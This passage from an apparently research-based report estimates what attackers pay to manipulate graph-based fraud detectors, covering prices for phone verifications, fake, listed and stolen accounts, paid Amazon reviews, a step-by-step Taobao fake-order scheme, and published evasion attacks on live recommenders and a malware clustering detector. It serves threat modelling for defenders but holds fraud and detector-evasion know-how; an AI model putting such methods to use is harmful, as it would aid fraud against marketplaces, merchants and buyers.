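Most online platforms text a code to new users to check that they are real people. Sellers with thousands of SIM cards or virtual phone numbers receive these codes for other people. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, Science, 2025) presents the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), which tracks the daily price of such verifications for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms.

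The team found 17 sellers, ranked them by web traffic and concentrated on the top ten. From these it chose sellers that publish both their prices and their stock and whose verifications seem to be of similar quality. COTSI's *Methodology* gives the number chosen as five, while the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* says that the index uses four at any one time. A script collects the price and the number of verifications on offer for each combination of platform and country. The index then weights each price $p_i$ by the stock $s_i$:

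$$\bar p=\frac{\sum_i s_i\,p_i}{\sum_i s_i}.$$

If one seller offers 9,000 verifications at $0.10 each and another offers 1,000 at $1.00, the average price weighted by stock is $0.19, while the unweighted average is $0.55. Both averages are based on asking prices rather than what buyers pay, and a large stock of cheap verifications lowers the weighted average even if few people want them.

The table shows averages for the year to July 2025, as the University of Cambridge reports them.

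| Country, across platforms | Average price | Platform, across countries | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | X, Instagram | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 | Meta, Shopify | $0.08 |

The Cambridge team attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. Such rules protect a platform only if the attacker needs a local number. Most readers wouldn't notice that a Facebook account posting about an American election was registered in Russia, so an attacker can register accounts in whichever country is cheapest. WhatsApp and Telegram show users' phone numbers, which reveal the country. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, verification prices rose by an average of 15% on WhatsApp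 and 12% on Telegram. The team found no such link for Facebook or Instagram. The team suspects that political campaigns were buying local accounts.

A low price doesn't necessarily mean a platform has weak defences. One SIM card can be used to verify accounts on hundreds of platforms, and sellers recover its cost mainly from popular ones such as Facebook and Telegram, so they can sell verifications for a small marketplace at almost any price. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the study's leaders, suggested in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025) that stricter vetting may explain the higher prices for messaging apps. WhatsApp told reporters that it also screens users by "technical and behavioral signals". A price can reflect SIM costs, demand and the platform's own checks, and the average doesn't separate them.

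Verification attempts can also fail. The Cambridge researchers successfully verified US Facebook accounts in 21% of attempts with one large provider and over 90% with another. Much of the gap comes from the type of number. Many platforms recognise and block virtual numbers, whereas a physical SIM from an ordinary phone company looks like any other customer's. If a provider charges $p$ per attempt, gives no refund for failures and succeeds with probability $q$, a working verification costs $p/q$ on average. At $0.08 per attempt, that is $0.38 at a 21% success rate and $0.09 at 90%.

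A successful verification only gets the attacker past the phone check. On Shopify, for example, it doesn't make the new user an approved merchant.

### Ready-made and aged accounts

Two studies of ready-made accounts found prices that differ by a factor of thousands, because they looked at different goods.

*Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), a report from a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, compares average prices for basic fake accounts in three markets in 2025. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (Beluri, Stivala and colleagues, 2024) covers 38,253 listings collected from 11 public marketplaces between February and June 2024. Many of the sellers advertised accounts that already had followers. Those who gave a number claimed a median of about 3,000 followers on X and 27,000 on Instagram.

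| Platform | Basic account, 2025 average | Listed account, 2024 median asking price |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | €0.086 | $14 |
| X | €0.013 | $17 |
| Instagram | €0.008 | $298 |
| TikTok | €0.072 | $755 |
| YouTube | €0.067 | $759 |

On Instagram, the listed account costs tens of thousands of times as much as the basic one. A fraudster who only needs an account to post a review has no reason to pay for 27,000 followers. But the basic account may have no history, and a detector that uses account age or past activity could treat it much like a new registration.

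A basic Instagram account costs less than a tenth of the average Instagram verification in the Cambridge index, even though somebody had to register the account. Neither study explains the difference, but the markets and dates differ, and sellers may be selling off old accounts that they expect the platform to close soon. An operator therefore can't treat the verification price as the minimum an attacker has to pay.

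The higher prices need caution too. Beluri and colleagues recorded asking prices, which sellers can set as high as they like. Of the $64 million combined value they report, $38 million comes from 345 listings, under 1% of the total. The $64 million also doesn't fit their other figures. They put the largest sum for any one platform at $12.8 million and Facebook's at $0.15 million, so all five platforms together could reach at most about $51 million. They also give two different overall medians, $157 and $120. The medians for each platform are more useful, because a few extreme prices hardly affect them.

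Follower counts don't explain the prices well. Sellers of Facebook accounts claimed the most followers, with a median of 76,050, yet their listings had the lowest median price. The claims may be unreliable. TikTok sellers who gave a number claimed a median of 20,807 followers, but the TikTok accounts that Beluri and colleagues could look up had a median of one follower. The two groups may not be the same accounts, since only 29% of all listings linked to a profile.

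An attacker might pay more for an old account because a new one would take too long to age. Over 70% of the accounts with visible profiles were less than about three and a half years old, so older ones were available but in the minority. Beluri and colleagues don't report how price varies with age, which an operator would need to know to estimate the extra cost of an older account.

A bought account's history can also make the buyer easier to detect. About a third of the visible accounts had published posts that Beluri and colleagues classified as scams, including fake investment offers and requests for followers in return for rewards that never came. A graph detector could score the account's later activity as more suspicious because of those posts.

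The researchers also looked for groups of accounts that shared a name, description, email address or similar detail. Fewer than 5% of the visible accounts belonged to such a group, although the share was about 20% on X. This suggests that public profile data would reveal few links between accounts from the same seller. The platform can also see data such as devices and IP addresses, so the true number of links could be much higher.

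### Access to a genuine person's account

The best price data on stolen access are now several years old. In *Malware Finances and Operations*, Nurmi, Niemelä and Brumley (2023) collected asking prices from two markets and studied criminals who infect computers with software that copies saved passwords and browser data.

Each listing on the first market offered everything the software had taken from one person's device. Nurmi and colleagues gathered about half a million of these listings between April 2019 and May 2022. The median price was $5, and 91% of prices were between $1 and $20. The second market sold individual accounts, such as PayPal or Spotify logins. The researchers checked a random sample of its 33,896 pages by hand and used 599 that offered a single account with a clear price. The median price was $7, and 91% of prices were between $1 and $30.

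A single account therefore had a higher median price than a whole device, even though a device came with logins for 48 services on average. The buyer of a device doesn't know which logins still work, or whether any are worth having. Nurmi and colleagues describe criminals who buy access to a device, test the accounts and resell the good ones separately, so part of the $7 pays for sorting and checking.

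They also fitted a line to the device prices:

$$\text{price}=0.05\times\text{services}+6.26.$$

Each additional service raised the asking price by only five cents, and the victim's country made no difference. The fitted line gives a price of $8.66 for 48 services, which is above the $5 median because some very expensive listings, up to $350, raise the line.

These figures are historical. The FBI seized the device market in 2023, and prices elsewhere may have changed since. More recent statistics show that account takeover remains common, but they cover cases and losses instead of prices.

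In the United Kingdom, the fraud-prevention organisation Cifas recorded more than 78,000 account takeovers in 2025, 6% more than in 2024. Mobile phone accounts, online retail accounts and personal credit cards made up about 90% of them. Cifas' *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* reports nearly 40,000 takeovers in the first half of 2026, up 5%, with takeovers of online retail accounts up 84%. Online retail accounts are the closest of these to marketplace accounts, though thieves may want them only to order goods at the owner's expense, not to post reviews.

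American victims lost $359.7 million to account takeover in 2025, according to FBI figures in Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026). TransUnion reported a 37% rise in the rate of suspected takeovers from 2024 to 2025 in its *H1 2026 Fraud Trends Report* (2026). The company has a commercial interest in the subject, and its figure covers suspected rather than proven fraud.

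An account with a saved payment card is worth money to anyone who can spend from it, so a review fraudster who wants the account has to compete with those buyers and pay for card access they may never use. Accounts with a long record of reviews and no payment details might be cheaper, but neither market in the 2023 study has a separate price for them.

### What the price leaves out

An account's purchase price does not indicate how long the account will last. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues identified 30,011 fake accounts that had liked, commented on or otherwise engaged with their test posts, and checked five weeks later which still existed. The average removal rate across seven platforms was 50.4%, up from 13% in 2024, but it ranged from 4% to 96%.

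If a platform removes a share $r$ of accounts, an attacker has to buy $1/(1-r)$ accounts for each one that survives. The next table applies this to the price of a basic account.

| Platform | Price of a basic account | Removed within five weeks | Price per surviving account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | €0.008 | 22% | €0.01 |
| X | €0.013 | 82% | €0.07 |
| TikTok | €0.072 | 4% | €0.08 |
| Facebook | €0.086 | 39% | €0.14 |
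| YouTube | €0.067 | 55% | €0.15 |
| Bluesky | €0.116 | 55% | €0.26 |
| VKontakte | €0.715 | 96% | €17.88 |

The last column is only a rough guide, because the researchers tracked different accounts from the ones whose prices they compared. It still shows how much removals can raise the price per surviving account. A basic account on X costs less than a fifth as much as one on TikTok, but after five weeks the prices per surviving account are almost equal. On VKontakte, a Russian social network, removals multiply the price per surviving account by 25.

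At these removal rates, if platforms removed accounts independently of each other, the chance that ten accounts would all last five weeks is 66% on TikTok, 8% on Instagram and under 1% on Facebook. Platforms often close related accounts together, so an attacker would be more likely to keep all ten or lose all ten than if removals were independent.

A fake link can outlast the account that made it. VKontakte removed 96% of the accounts within five weeks, but about 70% of the fake activity was still there after four weeks. If an operator closes an account but leaves its reviews in the training data, the poisoning remains, so this kind of attack depends on whether the link survives.

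Beluri and colleagues tracked listed accounts instead of active bots and found that 19.7% later became inactive. The rate was 48% on TikTok and 46% on Instagram but only about 5% on YouTube. They count all of these as successes for the platforms, although the owners may have deleted or renamed some accounts themselves. TikTok appears to be one of the strictest platforms in their study but the most lenient in the Riga test. The two studies tracked different accounts in different years, and a removal rate measured for one kind of account can't be used for another.

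The price of an account also excludes upkeep. In PPC Land's *AI cuts scam farm entry cost to $5,000, HUMAN Security research shows*, the security company HUMAN estimates that 25 rented virtual phones with supporting fraud services cost $2,970 a month, or about $119 per phone. If each phone ran ten accounts, upkeep would be about $12 per account per month, a hundred times the price of an Amazon verification. The estimate covers operations such as romance scams, which need long conversations with victims. An account used to post a single review needs far less upkeep.

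New accounts also lack links and history, and adding them takes money or time. Someone who needs only links can buy them from a seller who keeps the accounts. COTSI quotes a price of €10 for 10,000 likes or 200 comments, based on the Riga centre's 2022–2023 study. That is €0.001 per like and €0.05 per comment. Comments probably cost more because they need some text. Sellers can charge so little because they reuse accounts. In the 2025 test, each fake account delivered about three likes, comments or other actions to the researchers' posts, and the sellers presumably used it for other customers too.

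A stolen password may not be enough to log in, because many services also ask for a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. The device market in the 2023 study weakened this protection by selling copies of sessions in which the victim had already logged in. Nurmi and colleagues call such access perishable, so a buyer can't count on having it when the platform next trains its model. Criminals can also take over the victim's phone number to intercept the codes. Cifas reports that these unauthorised SIM swaps rose by 402% in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier. The $7 price doesn't include the effort of doing this for each victim.

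Finally, an attacker who needs a particular account is unlikely to find it on these markets. About 240,000 of the devices offered over three years came with a Facebook login, when Facebook had 2.9 billion monthly users. If each login belonged to a different user and every user was equally likely to be a victim, the chance of finding one particular person there was about 1 in 12,000, and the chance of finding any of a merchant's 100 reviewers was less than 1%. Taking over a chosen account means deceiving or hacking its owner, and the median price of $7 does not show what that costs.

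### Ten thousand accounts in dollars

In Ma, Ding and Mei's experiments, the attacker controlled 1% of the nodes. On a marketplace with a million accounts, that would be 10,000 accounts. The table shows what that many would cost at some of the measured prices.

| What the attacker buys | Price each | Price of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Phone verifications for Amazon | $0.12 | $1,200 |
| Stolen access to single accounts | $7 | $70,000 |
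| Listed accounts on X | $17 | $170,000 |
| Listed accounts on Instagram | $298 | $2,980,000 |

Neither $1,200 nor $70,000 is the cost of the attack. The $1,200 buys 10,000 codes, some of which won't work. The rest would create new accounts with no links, whereas the attacker in the experiment controlled existing, connected accounts.

The larger sum would buy the right kind of node, but there probably aren't enough of these accounts for sale. The market with the $7 median had 33,896 pages for all services together, so 10,000 accounts on one marketplace would have equalled nearly 30% of everything on offer. A bulk buyer would have pushed up the price long before getting that many. Buying whole devices would not solve the problem. If 1% of victims had an account on the target marketplace, all of the roughly 480,000 devices listed over three years would have yielded only 4,800 accounts.

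The attacker also could not have chosen which accounts they got. Random accounts did much less damage than well-chosen ones in the experiment on Cora, so the attacker would need more than 10,000 random accounts to match the effect of 10,000 well-chosen ones.

Wang, Dou and colleagues attacked fake-news detectors and found that a hired person was worth at most ten bots on the Gossipcop data, but they left open which was the better purchase. At $0.10 per verification for X, ten bots cost $1. If X removed 82% of bots before they had any effect, ten surviving bots would cost about $5.60. The median price of a listed X account is $17, and the account doesn't necessarily have the record of sharing only real news that the hired people had in the experiment. At these prices, bots are the better purchase unless running them costs more than about a dollar each.

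Most fraudsters need far fewer than 1% of a platform's accounts. AFGSM, the injection attack by Wang, Luo and colleagues, used ten new nodes against each target. Ten Amazon verifications would cost $1.20, and ten stolen accounts at $7 each would cost $70, so price is hardly an obstacle to attacking one small merchant. The attacker's main difficulties are keeping the accounts open, giving them a believable history and getting them linked to the right place in the graph. An attack on the whole classifier, however, needs more accounts as the platform grows, and at some point the market can't supply enough.

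## Why merchant accounts are harder to obtain and to use

An attacker could use ten Amazon verifications, bought for $1.20, to create ten buyer accounts, but they would not be enough to open a merchant account. Sellers on a large marketplace normally have to prove their identity and name a bank account for the proceeds, so a merchant node is much harder to add to the graph than a buyer node. Many attackers don't need to add one, though, because they are already merchants.

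### How a merchant differs from a buyer

A fake buyer can start placing orders and writing reviews soon after registration, whereas a new merchant has to wait for buyers to supply its orders and ratings. Much of the data a detector uses on a merchant, such as its sales, average rating and refund rate, summarises what buyers have done. Injection attacks in which the attacker freely sets a new node's features are therefore a poor model of a new merchant, because the merchant directly controls little more than its prices and product descriptions.

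An established merchant has the history that a new one lacks, and because it has many links, a few fake reviews hardly affect it.

The marketplace also handles the merchant's money. On Taobao, a large Chinese marketplace, the payment service Alipay holds the buyer's payment until the buyer is happy with the goods. Amazon lends money to some of its sellers. A merchant caught cheating can lose access to its earnings as well as its account, whereas the owner of a fake buyer account may lose only a few cents. Merchant accounts also attract thieves because of the money they handle.

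### What the law requires

In the United States, the INFORM Consumers Act requires marketplaces to check their "high-volume" sellers. The text on GovInfo, the federal government's document service, defines these as third-party sellers who had at least 200 sales of new or unused goods and at least $5,000 in revenue within a single 12-month period in the past two years.

Article 30 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) contains the equivalent duty. A platform must collect a trader's details before the trader may operate on it, according to *The Digital Services Act*, a guide from Ireland's consumer regulator, the CCPC. Traders may also use electronic identification, according to the copy of the article in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*.

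| | INFORM Consumers Act | Digital Services Act, Article 30 |
|---|---|---|
| When the duty begins | After 200 sales and $5,000 in revenue | Before the trader may sell |
| Identity | An individual's name; for a business, a copy of a representative's ID or an official business document | Name and a copy of an identity document, or electronic identification |
| Contact details | Email and phone number | Address, email and phone number |
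| Payment | Bank account number, or the payee's name if there is no account | Payment account details |
| Registration | Tax number | Trade register and number, if the trader has one |

Under the American law, the seller has ten days to supply the information after reaching the threshold, and the marketplace has another ten to verify it. If the seller doesn't respond, the marketplace must send a notice, wait up to ten days and then suspend the seller's sales. High-volume sellers must also confirm their details every year. Once a high-volume seller earns $20,000 a year on a marketplace, customers must be able to see its name, address and contact details, with some exceptions for people who work from home.

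An attacker could make 199 sales of $1,000 each, taking in $199,000, without becoming a high-volume seller. They could also spread sales across several merchant accounts and keep each below 200, as long as the marketplace doesn't notice that the accounts belong together. American law mainly makes it harder to run a merchant node with many sales, while European law makes it harder to add one at all. However, Article 29 excludes micro and small enterprises from the European duty, so a small marketplace may not have to make these checks.

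The INFORM Act also prohibits a marketplace from using data that it collected solely to comply with the act for any other purpose, unless the law requires it. This could affect fraud detection. A bank account shared by two merchants would be a useful link in a fraud graph, but the marketplace would need another reason to hold the account numbers. It usually has one, because it has to pay the merchants.

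Neither set of rules covers buyers.

### Amazon's checks and its count of blocked registrations

Amazon checks sellers earlier than American law requires. Amazon's *Trustworthy Shopping Experience Report* (2026) states that every new seller must pass verification before selling. Applicants provide government-issued identification, business credentials, bank statements and proof of address. Amazon looks for forged documents, compares the applicant with the identity document using images or video, and may repeat the checks later. It also looks for connections between a seller and people it has already caught.

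By its own count, Amazon blocked 6 million attempts to open selling accounts in 2020, 2.5 million in 2021 and over 800,000 in 2022. Its *Brand Protection Report* for 2023 gives a figure of over 700,000. The *Brand Protection Report* (2025) and the 2026 report no longer include the count.

Amazon attributes the fall to deterrence, including video calls with applicants and better machine learning. That may be right, but the number of blocked attempts can't establish it, because that number falls if fewer people try or if Amazon catches a smaller share of attempts. Suppose Amazon blocked exactly 700,000 attempts in 2023. About 7,000 more got through if it caught 99% of all attempts, and about 78,000 if it caught 90%. One attacker may also make many attempts, so the count doesn't show how many people gave up.

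### Merchant accounts from recruits and thieves

Criminals can get past an identity check by using a real person's identity. Amazon's 2026 report describes criminals who pay people to open selling accounts in their own names and then sell the accounts to others. Checking for forged documents won't catch these applicants, because their documents are genuine and match the person on the video. In 2025, Chinese police working with Amazon detained 151 brokers who had recruited people to open accounts or deceived them into doing so. Amazon doesn't report how many accounts the brokers supplied.

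Amazon also gives no price for these accounts. A broker would have to find a recruit with suitable papers, pay them and cover the risk of arrest, so the price is probably much higher than that of a fake buyer.

An attacker can also take over an existing merchant's account. Engadget (2019) reported on a court filing in which Amazon described a "serious" fraud campaign against roughly 100 sellers between May and October 2018. The thieves took money from sales and loans. According to PYMNTS's *Amazon Merchants Affected By Cyberattack*, Amazon believed the thieves had replaced the sellers' payment details with their own accounts at Barclays and Prepay Technologies. Amazon was still trying to find out how they had got in. A spokesperson mentioned phishing emails, but only as a general risk to sellers.

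Fortune (2019) dated the first fraudulent transfer to 16 May 2018 and reported that it was unclear how much the thieves had stolen. Amazon lent merchants more than $1 billion that year, but that figure covers all sellers and is a poor guide to the size of the theft.

The case shows that some attackers can obtain dozens of merchant accounts, although these thieves wanted cash, not to change a classifier's prediction. The chance to steal payouts would make a stolen merchant account more expensive for other attackers. If a marketplace owes a merchant $8,000 at the next payout and a thief has a one-in-four chance of diverting it, the login is worth $2,000 to the thief. A fraudster who wants the account for its good reputation would have to offer more than that, far above the $7 median for stolen access to ordinary accounts. The press reports on the 2018 case give no resale price.

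Theft can also add links to the graph. If several merchants' earnings suddenly go to the same bank account, the marketplace has evidence that connects them, even if the thief never changes their listings.

### Services that build a seller's reputation

A merchant who passes the checks still needs sales and ratings, and people have long sold fake ones. In *E-commerce Reputation Manipulation* (2015), Xu, Liu and colleagues examined five websites where Taobao sellers hired people to place fake orders. In two months of data from early 2014, they found 219,165 tasks from more than 11,000 sellers.

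A fake order worked as follows:

1. The seller deposited the price of the goods and a commission with the website, and set conditions for who could take the task.
2. A worker searched Taobao for the goods, looked at three other shops, spent five minutes on the seller's page and pretended to ask questions.
3. The worker paid through Alipay. For physical goods, the seller entered a real parcel-tracking number, bought for $0.40 to $0.70, but usually sent nothing.
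4. After a few days, the worker confirmed delivery and left a full rating and a good review. Alipay released the payment to the seller.
5. The website refunded the worker and paid the commission, after typically keeping 20% of it.

The seller therefore got back the price of the goods and paid only for the commission and the tracking number. The five websites earned at least $46,438, or about $0.21 per task. If all of this came from their 20% share, the average commission was about $1.06. Xu and colleagues describe a worker's reward as several dollars, so the average may have been higher.

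The websites also sold buyer accounts to workers, at $0.20 to $0.50 depending on the account's age and purchase history. Sellers could require an account that had made real purchases, had placed few fake orders and had never worked for the same shop. The last two conditions make the fraud harder to find in a graph, because they help sellers avoid the dense groups that FRAUDAR is designed to detect.

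Xu and colleagues identified the Taobao shops of about 4,000 of the sellers who bought orders and compared them with 4,000 randomly chosen legitimate shops. The sellers who bought orders gained reputation at least ten times as fast, and only 2.2% received a penalty. Their faster growth is expected, because Taobao added a point for every completed order with a good rating. The low penalty rate is more informative, although it describes Taobao's defences in 2014. One website had also begun to supply, within a day and for less than $100, as much reputation as an honest seller would take at least a year to gain.

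In *Characterizing Key Stakeholders in an Online Black-Hat Marketplace*, Farooqi, Ikram and colleagues (2015) studied an even more open market for reputation, SEOClerks. This public site mostly offered false search-engine links and social-media followers, and 99 of its users earned 56% of the estimated revenue. If a few suppliers also dominate the sale of shop reviews, their customers may share the same fake buyers, and a graph detector could use those connections.

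### The market for Amazon reviews

The best evidence on prices and effects comes from *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021), which studied Facebook groups where Amazon sellers looked for reviewers. On an average day in 2020 there were about 23 such groups, averaging around 16,000 members and 568 new requests each, although the same people may have belonged to several.

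Between October 2019 and June 2020, research assistants picked posts from these groups and searched Amazon for the advertised products, producing a sample of about 1,500 products. The team then followed their reviews, ratings and sales ranks, and compared the products with others in the same search results.

The reviewers were real customers in the United States with a history of reviews. They bought the product, usually waited about ten days and posted a five-star review, which Amazon marked as coming from a verified purchase. The seller then refunded the price through PayPal. For about 15% of products, the seller also paid the reviewer extra, on average $6.24.

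He and colleagues work out what a review costs the seller. If $P$ is the product's price, $\lambda$ the seller's gross margin, $\tau$ the sales tax rate, $F$ the PayPal fee and $c$ Amazon's commission, then without an extra payment

$$\text{cost}=P\,(1-\lambda+\tau+F+c).$$

If a product sells for $25 and costs $15 to make, then $\lambda=0.4$, and a fake review costs the seller about $19.37, including sales tax of 6.56%, a PayPal fee of 2.9% and a commission of 8%. Most of this is the $15 product, which is the reviewer's pay. Each extra sale to an ordinary customer earns the seller $P(\lambda-c)=\$8$, so the review pays for itself after 2.4 extra sales. If the product cost $20 to make, the seller would need 8.1. Fake reviews are therefore most profitable for goods that are cheap to make relative to their price.

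After the sellers began recruiting, the number of new reviews per week roughly doubled. The average rating in new reviews rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars, then fell back within two to four weeks. Sales rose and stayed higher for more than a month, but dropped after the recruiting ended. These changes alone don't prove that the reviews increased sales, because a seller might advertise or cut prices at the same time. He et al. therefore used a short period when Amazon deleted many reviews at once. Products whose sellers had bought reviews just before the deletion didn't get the usual boost and served as a comparison group. The researchers concluded that the fake reviews had a large effect on sales.

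Amazon deleted about half of all reviews for the products in the sample, but took more than 100 days on average to do so. If an operator retrained a detector every month, many of these reviews would have been in the training data for three rounds or more. Reviews can therefore poison a detector even if they are eventually caught.

Most of the products were already established when the team first saw their sellers recruiting, with a median age of 156 days, a median of 45 reviews and an average rating of 4.4 stars. A detector that only checks new merchants would miss most of this market. Buyers were probably worse off, since the share of one-star reviews rose after the recruiting stopped.

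Honest merchants can also suffer. *Misinformation and Mistrust*, a later study of fake reviews on Amazon, points out that manipulation lowers trust in ratings in general, which can lead customers to overlook good products. A cheating merchant can therefore harm its rivals without changing their accounts or adding links to them.

### Why a merchant rarely needs a rival's account

A merchant who wants to mislead the marketplace already controls the node that matters most to it, its own account. Taking over a rival's account wouldn't let the merchant write customers' reviews. Paying buyers for links is simpler and requires no stolen passwords.

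He and colleagues use their cost formula to explain why sellers rarely buy bad reviews of competitors. To get a verified review of a rival's $25 product, the attacker would have to reimburse the reviewer for the full price, tax and PayPal fee, about $27.37. That is $8 more than a good review of its own product would cost, and the rival keeps the profit on the sale. Any customers the rival loses may also go to many other merchants instead of the attacker.

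That argument concerns ratings and sales. At least where reviews don't require a purchase, an attacker who wants a detector to flag the rival as fraudulent could have obviously fake accounts give the rival five stars, so that the rival appears to have bought the reviews. This would need only cheap buyer accounts, and the usual signs of a low-quality account would help the attack.

### One merchant, many buyers

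For a marketplace, a suitable threat model would give the attacker one merchant node to start with, a few more at a high price, and many buyer nodes at a low price. Almost all new links would run from buyers to merchants, and the attacker could not delete those of honest customers. The budget then has separate terms for obtaining accounts and using them:

$$k_M\,(n_M-1)+k_B\,n_B+\sum_{\text{new links}}c_b\ \le\ C.$$

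Here $n_M$ is the number of merchant accounts, and $k_M$ is the price of each one after the first, which the attacker already has. The attacker buys $n_B$ buyer accounts for $k_B$ each. Each new order or review costs $c_b$, which depends on the buyer $b$, and $C$ is the total budget.

The formula also covers people whose accounts the attacker never controls, such as hired reviewers. They add nothing to $n_B$ but have a high $c_b$, about $19.37 for the $25 product above. If the merchant instead orders from its own fake buyers and ships an empty box, it avoids the cost of the product and the PayPal fee. It still pays about $3.64 in sales tax and Amazon's commission, plus postage and the running costs of the account. A merchant with $2,000 could afford 103 reviews from hired reviewers or several hundred from fake buyers.

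The 103 reviews would be enough to change an ordinary product's neighborhood in the graph. A product that started with the sample's median of 45 reviews would then have 148, about 70% of them paid for. Because the reviewers are real people with real purchase histories, their features may make a GNN more likely to classify the product as genuine. The main risk for the merchant is that the same reviewers also work for other cheats, which would place the product two links away from all of those cheats' products.

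The attacker in the fraud experiments most similar to this one is Dou and colleagues' spammer, who posts reviews to raise merchants' revenue. A more complete test would also include hired customers and fake orders, which change a merchant's sales record as well as its rating.

There is no figure for $k_M$, the price of a merchant account. This price matters a great deal to a counterfeiter who needs a new shop after every ban, but hardly at all to a merchant promoting its own shop, who has no extra accounts to buy ($n_M-1=0$). An operator could estimate the price from its own investigations, for example by asking detained brokers what they charged, and then test the detector over a range of prices.

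## What deployed systems and practitioners show

Most experiments on graph attacks use a stored graph and a detector that doesn't respond to the attack. Two studies from 2017 came closer to real conditions. One attacked the recommenders of five live websites, and the other a rebuilt version of a commercial malware detector, using real network traffic. Neither target was a graph neural network, but in both cases the attacker could change the graph only through its own activity.

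### Fake visits on live websites

Many shopping and video sites show a list such as "People who viewed this also viewed". A site can build this list from a graph whose nodes are items and whose edge weights, $w_{ij}$, count how many times somebody visited both item $i$ and item $j$. Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, inflated these weights with software that visited pairs of items.

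The site fills item $i$'s list with the items that have the highest similarity to it:

$$s_{ij}=\frac{w_{ij}}{f(w_i,w_j)},$$

where $w_i$ is the total number of visits to item $i$. According to the companies' own publications, YouTube used $f=w_iw_j$ and Amazon used $f=\sqrt{w_iw_j}$. Both formulas favour obscure items. Suppose the last video on a list has 20,000 views and shares 1,000 visits with the video being watched. A target with 500 views would need 27 fake joint visits to overtake it under YouTube's formula and 186 under Amazon's.

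The attacker chooses which items' lists should include the target, then solves a linear optimisation problem to divide its fake visits among those items. It never sees the graph. YouTube shows the lists and each video's view count, while eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn show only the lists, so on those sites the attacker has to estimate each item's popularity.

On each site, the researchers spent three weeks trying to promote 20 items and demote 20 others, using a single computer. On YouTube they made about 2,400 fake joint visits every 12 hours, or roughly 100,000 in all. On average, each promoted video appeared on the lists of more than 200 other videos, which had over 600,000 views between them. Those are past views, so far fewer people could have seen the promoted video.

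The attack reached fewer items on other sites. A promoted restaurant on Yelp appeared on the lists of more than 20 others, and a promoted item on LinkedIn gained a place on about 15 lists. A smaller share of attempts succeeded on eBay than on YouTube, which Yang, Gong and Cai attribute to eBay's hidden view counts.

The team registered only ten accounts on eBay, which gave more weight to visits from registered users, and used five real people's accounts on LinkedIn. A service that disguised the computer's location cost about $10 a month. The accounts and individual links would therefore have cost almost nothing in the budget formula for a marketplace.

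The researchers didn't try to fake joint purchases, because they would have had to buy the goods. On Amazon, some of the lists they had manipulated disappeared because the site switched to a list based on purchases once an item had sold about five times within a certain period. A site can therefore make the same recommender much more expensive to attack by basing its links on purchases.

The attacker couldn't erase real visits to an item, but it could also demote the item by promoting others until they pushed it off the list. This took more fake visits than simply promoting an item, but it worked for over half of the chosen lists on YouTube. Preventing attackers from deleting links therefore gives limited protection if the site shows only the top few results.

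Hiding information helped more, at least in simulations. When a site showed view counts only in ranges of 2,000, the attack did about 40% less damage. The live tests are nine years old, and the researchers reported the weaknesses to the companies, so the same attack may no longer work.

### A malware detector and three levels of knowledge

Some malware contacts its operators by trying many computer-generated domain names, most of which don't exist. Pleiades, a commercially deployed detector, looks for these failed attempts. It links each computer to the non-existent domains that computer tried and groups domains tried by the same computers. It then identifies the malware family from the character patterns in each group.

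In *Practical Attacks Against Graph-based Clustering* (2017), Chen, Monrose and colleagues rebuilt Pleiades and tested it offline on 12 days of traffic from a large American telecommunications company. On an average day, 262,000 computers looked up 1.8 million non-existent domains.

The attacker can change only what the computers it has infected look up. Chen and colleagues kept this limit fixed and varied what the attacker could see. In every case, the attacker knew the detector's methods and settings and could test its changes on the classifier or a good substitute.

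In the attack in the table, infected computers add a harmless-looking lookup for each malicious lookup. The last column concerns the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct malware family after the attack.

| Knowledge | What the attacker can see | Probability of the correct family |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Its own infected computers and public information | Median of 0% |
| Moderate | Also the traffic of a university network | Below 20% for 98.3% of the groups |
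| Perfect | Also the detector's whole graph | Median of 10% |

Chen and colleagues report that the detector's accuracy fell from 99.6% to zero after the attack. Some groups apparently kept a probability of up to 80% for the correct family, which is hard to reconcile with zero accuracy. Before the attack, the median was 100%. Seeing the whole graph gave the attacker no clear advantage, so keeping the graph secret would not have protected this detector.

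The extra lookups made few infected computers easier to spot. About 91% of these computers already looked up more non-existent domains than 95% of all computers on the network, and the attack hardly changed their rank. The other 9% rose on average from the 70th percentile to the 89th.

A different attack makes the infected computers share fewer domains, so that the detector no longer groups those domains together. This costs the attacker some control over its own machines. Chen and colleagues measure the loss with the density of the attacker's part of the graph:

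$$D=\frac{\text{links in use}}{\text{computers}\times\text{domains}}.$$

The researchers' example has ten computers, 618 domains and a density of 0.48. With the detector's standard setting of 35 numbers to represent each node, the attacker could hide by keeping 380 domains and having all ten computers look up each of them. The attacker would lose some domains, but the density would rise to 0.61. When the researchers used 200 numbers per node, the attacker could keep only 60 domains, and the density fell to 0.10, almost 80% below the original.

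A price list for accounts would not include this drawback of manipulation. Fraudsters on a marketplace face a similar drawback if they spread their fake reviews too thinly for a detector to connect, because each merchant then gets fewer reviews.

Chen and colleagues also retrained the classifier on groups that contained the extra lookups. It then mislabelled an average of 7.3% of groups, even when the attacker added twice as many lookups as in the training examples. However, false alarms became more common for most malware families, with the rate for one family rising from 0.32% to 1.64%. The retrained classifier could still fail against a kind of noise that was not in its training examples.

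The real traffic also contained some evasion. The Pykspa malware looked up a second set of generated domains and some harmless ones, and Qakbot produced decoy names when it detected that an analyst was testing it. Chen and colleagues describe these efforts as in their infancy. Malware authors were already adding misleading links in 2017, but there is no sign that they used an optimisation method to choose them.

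### How Facebook uses an account's neighbours

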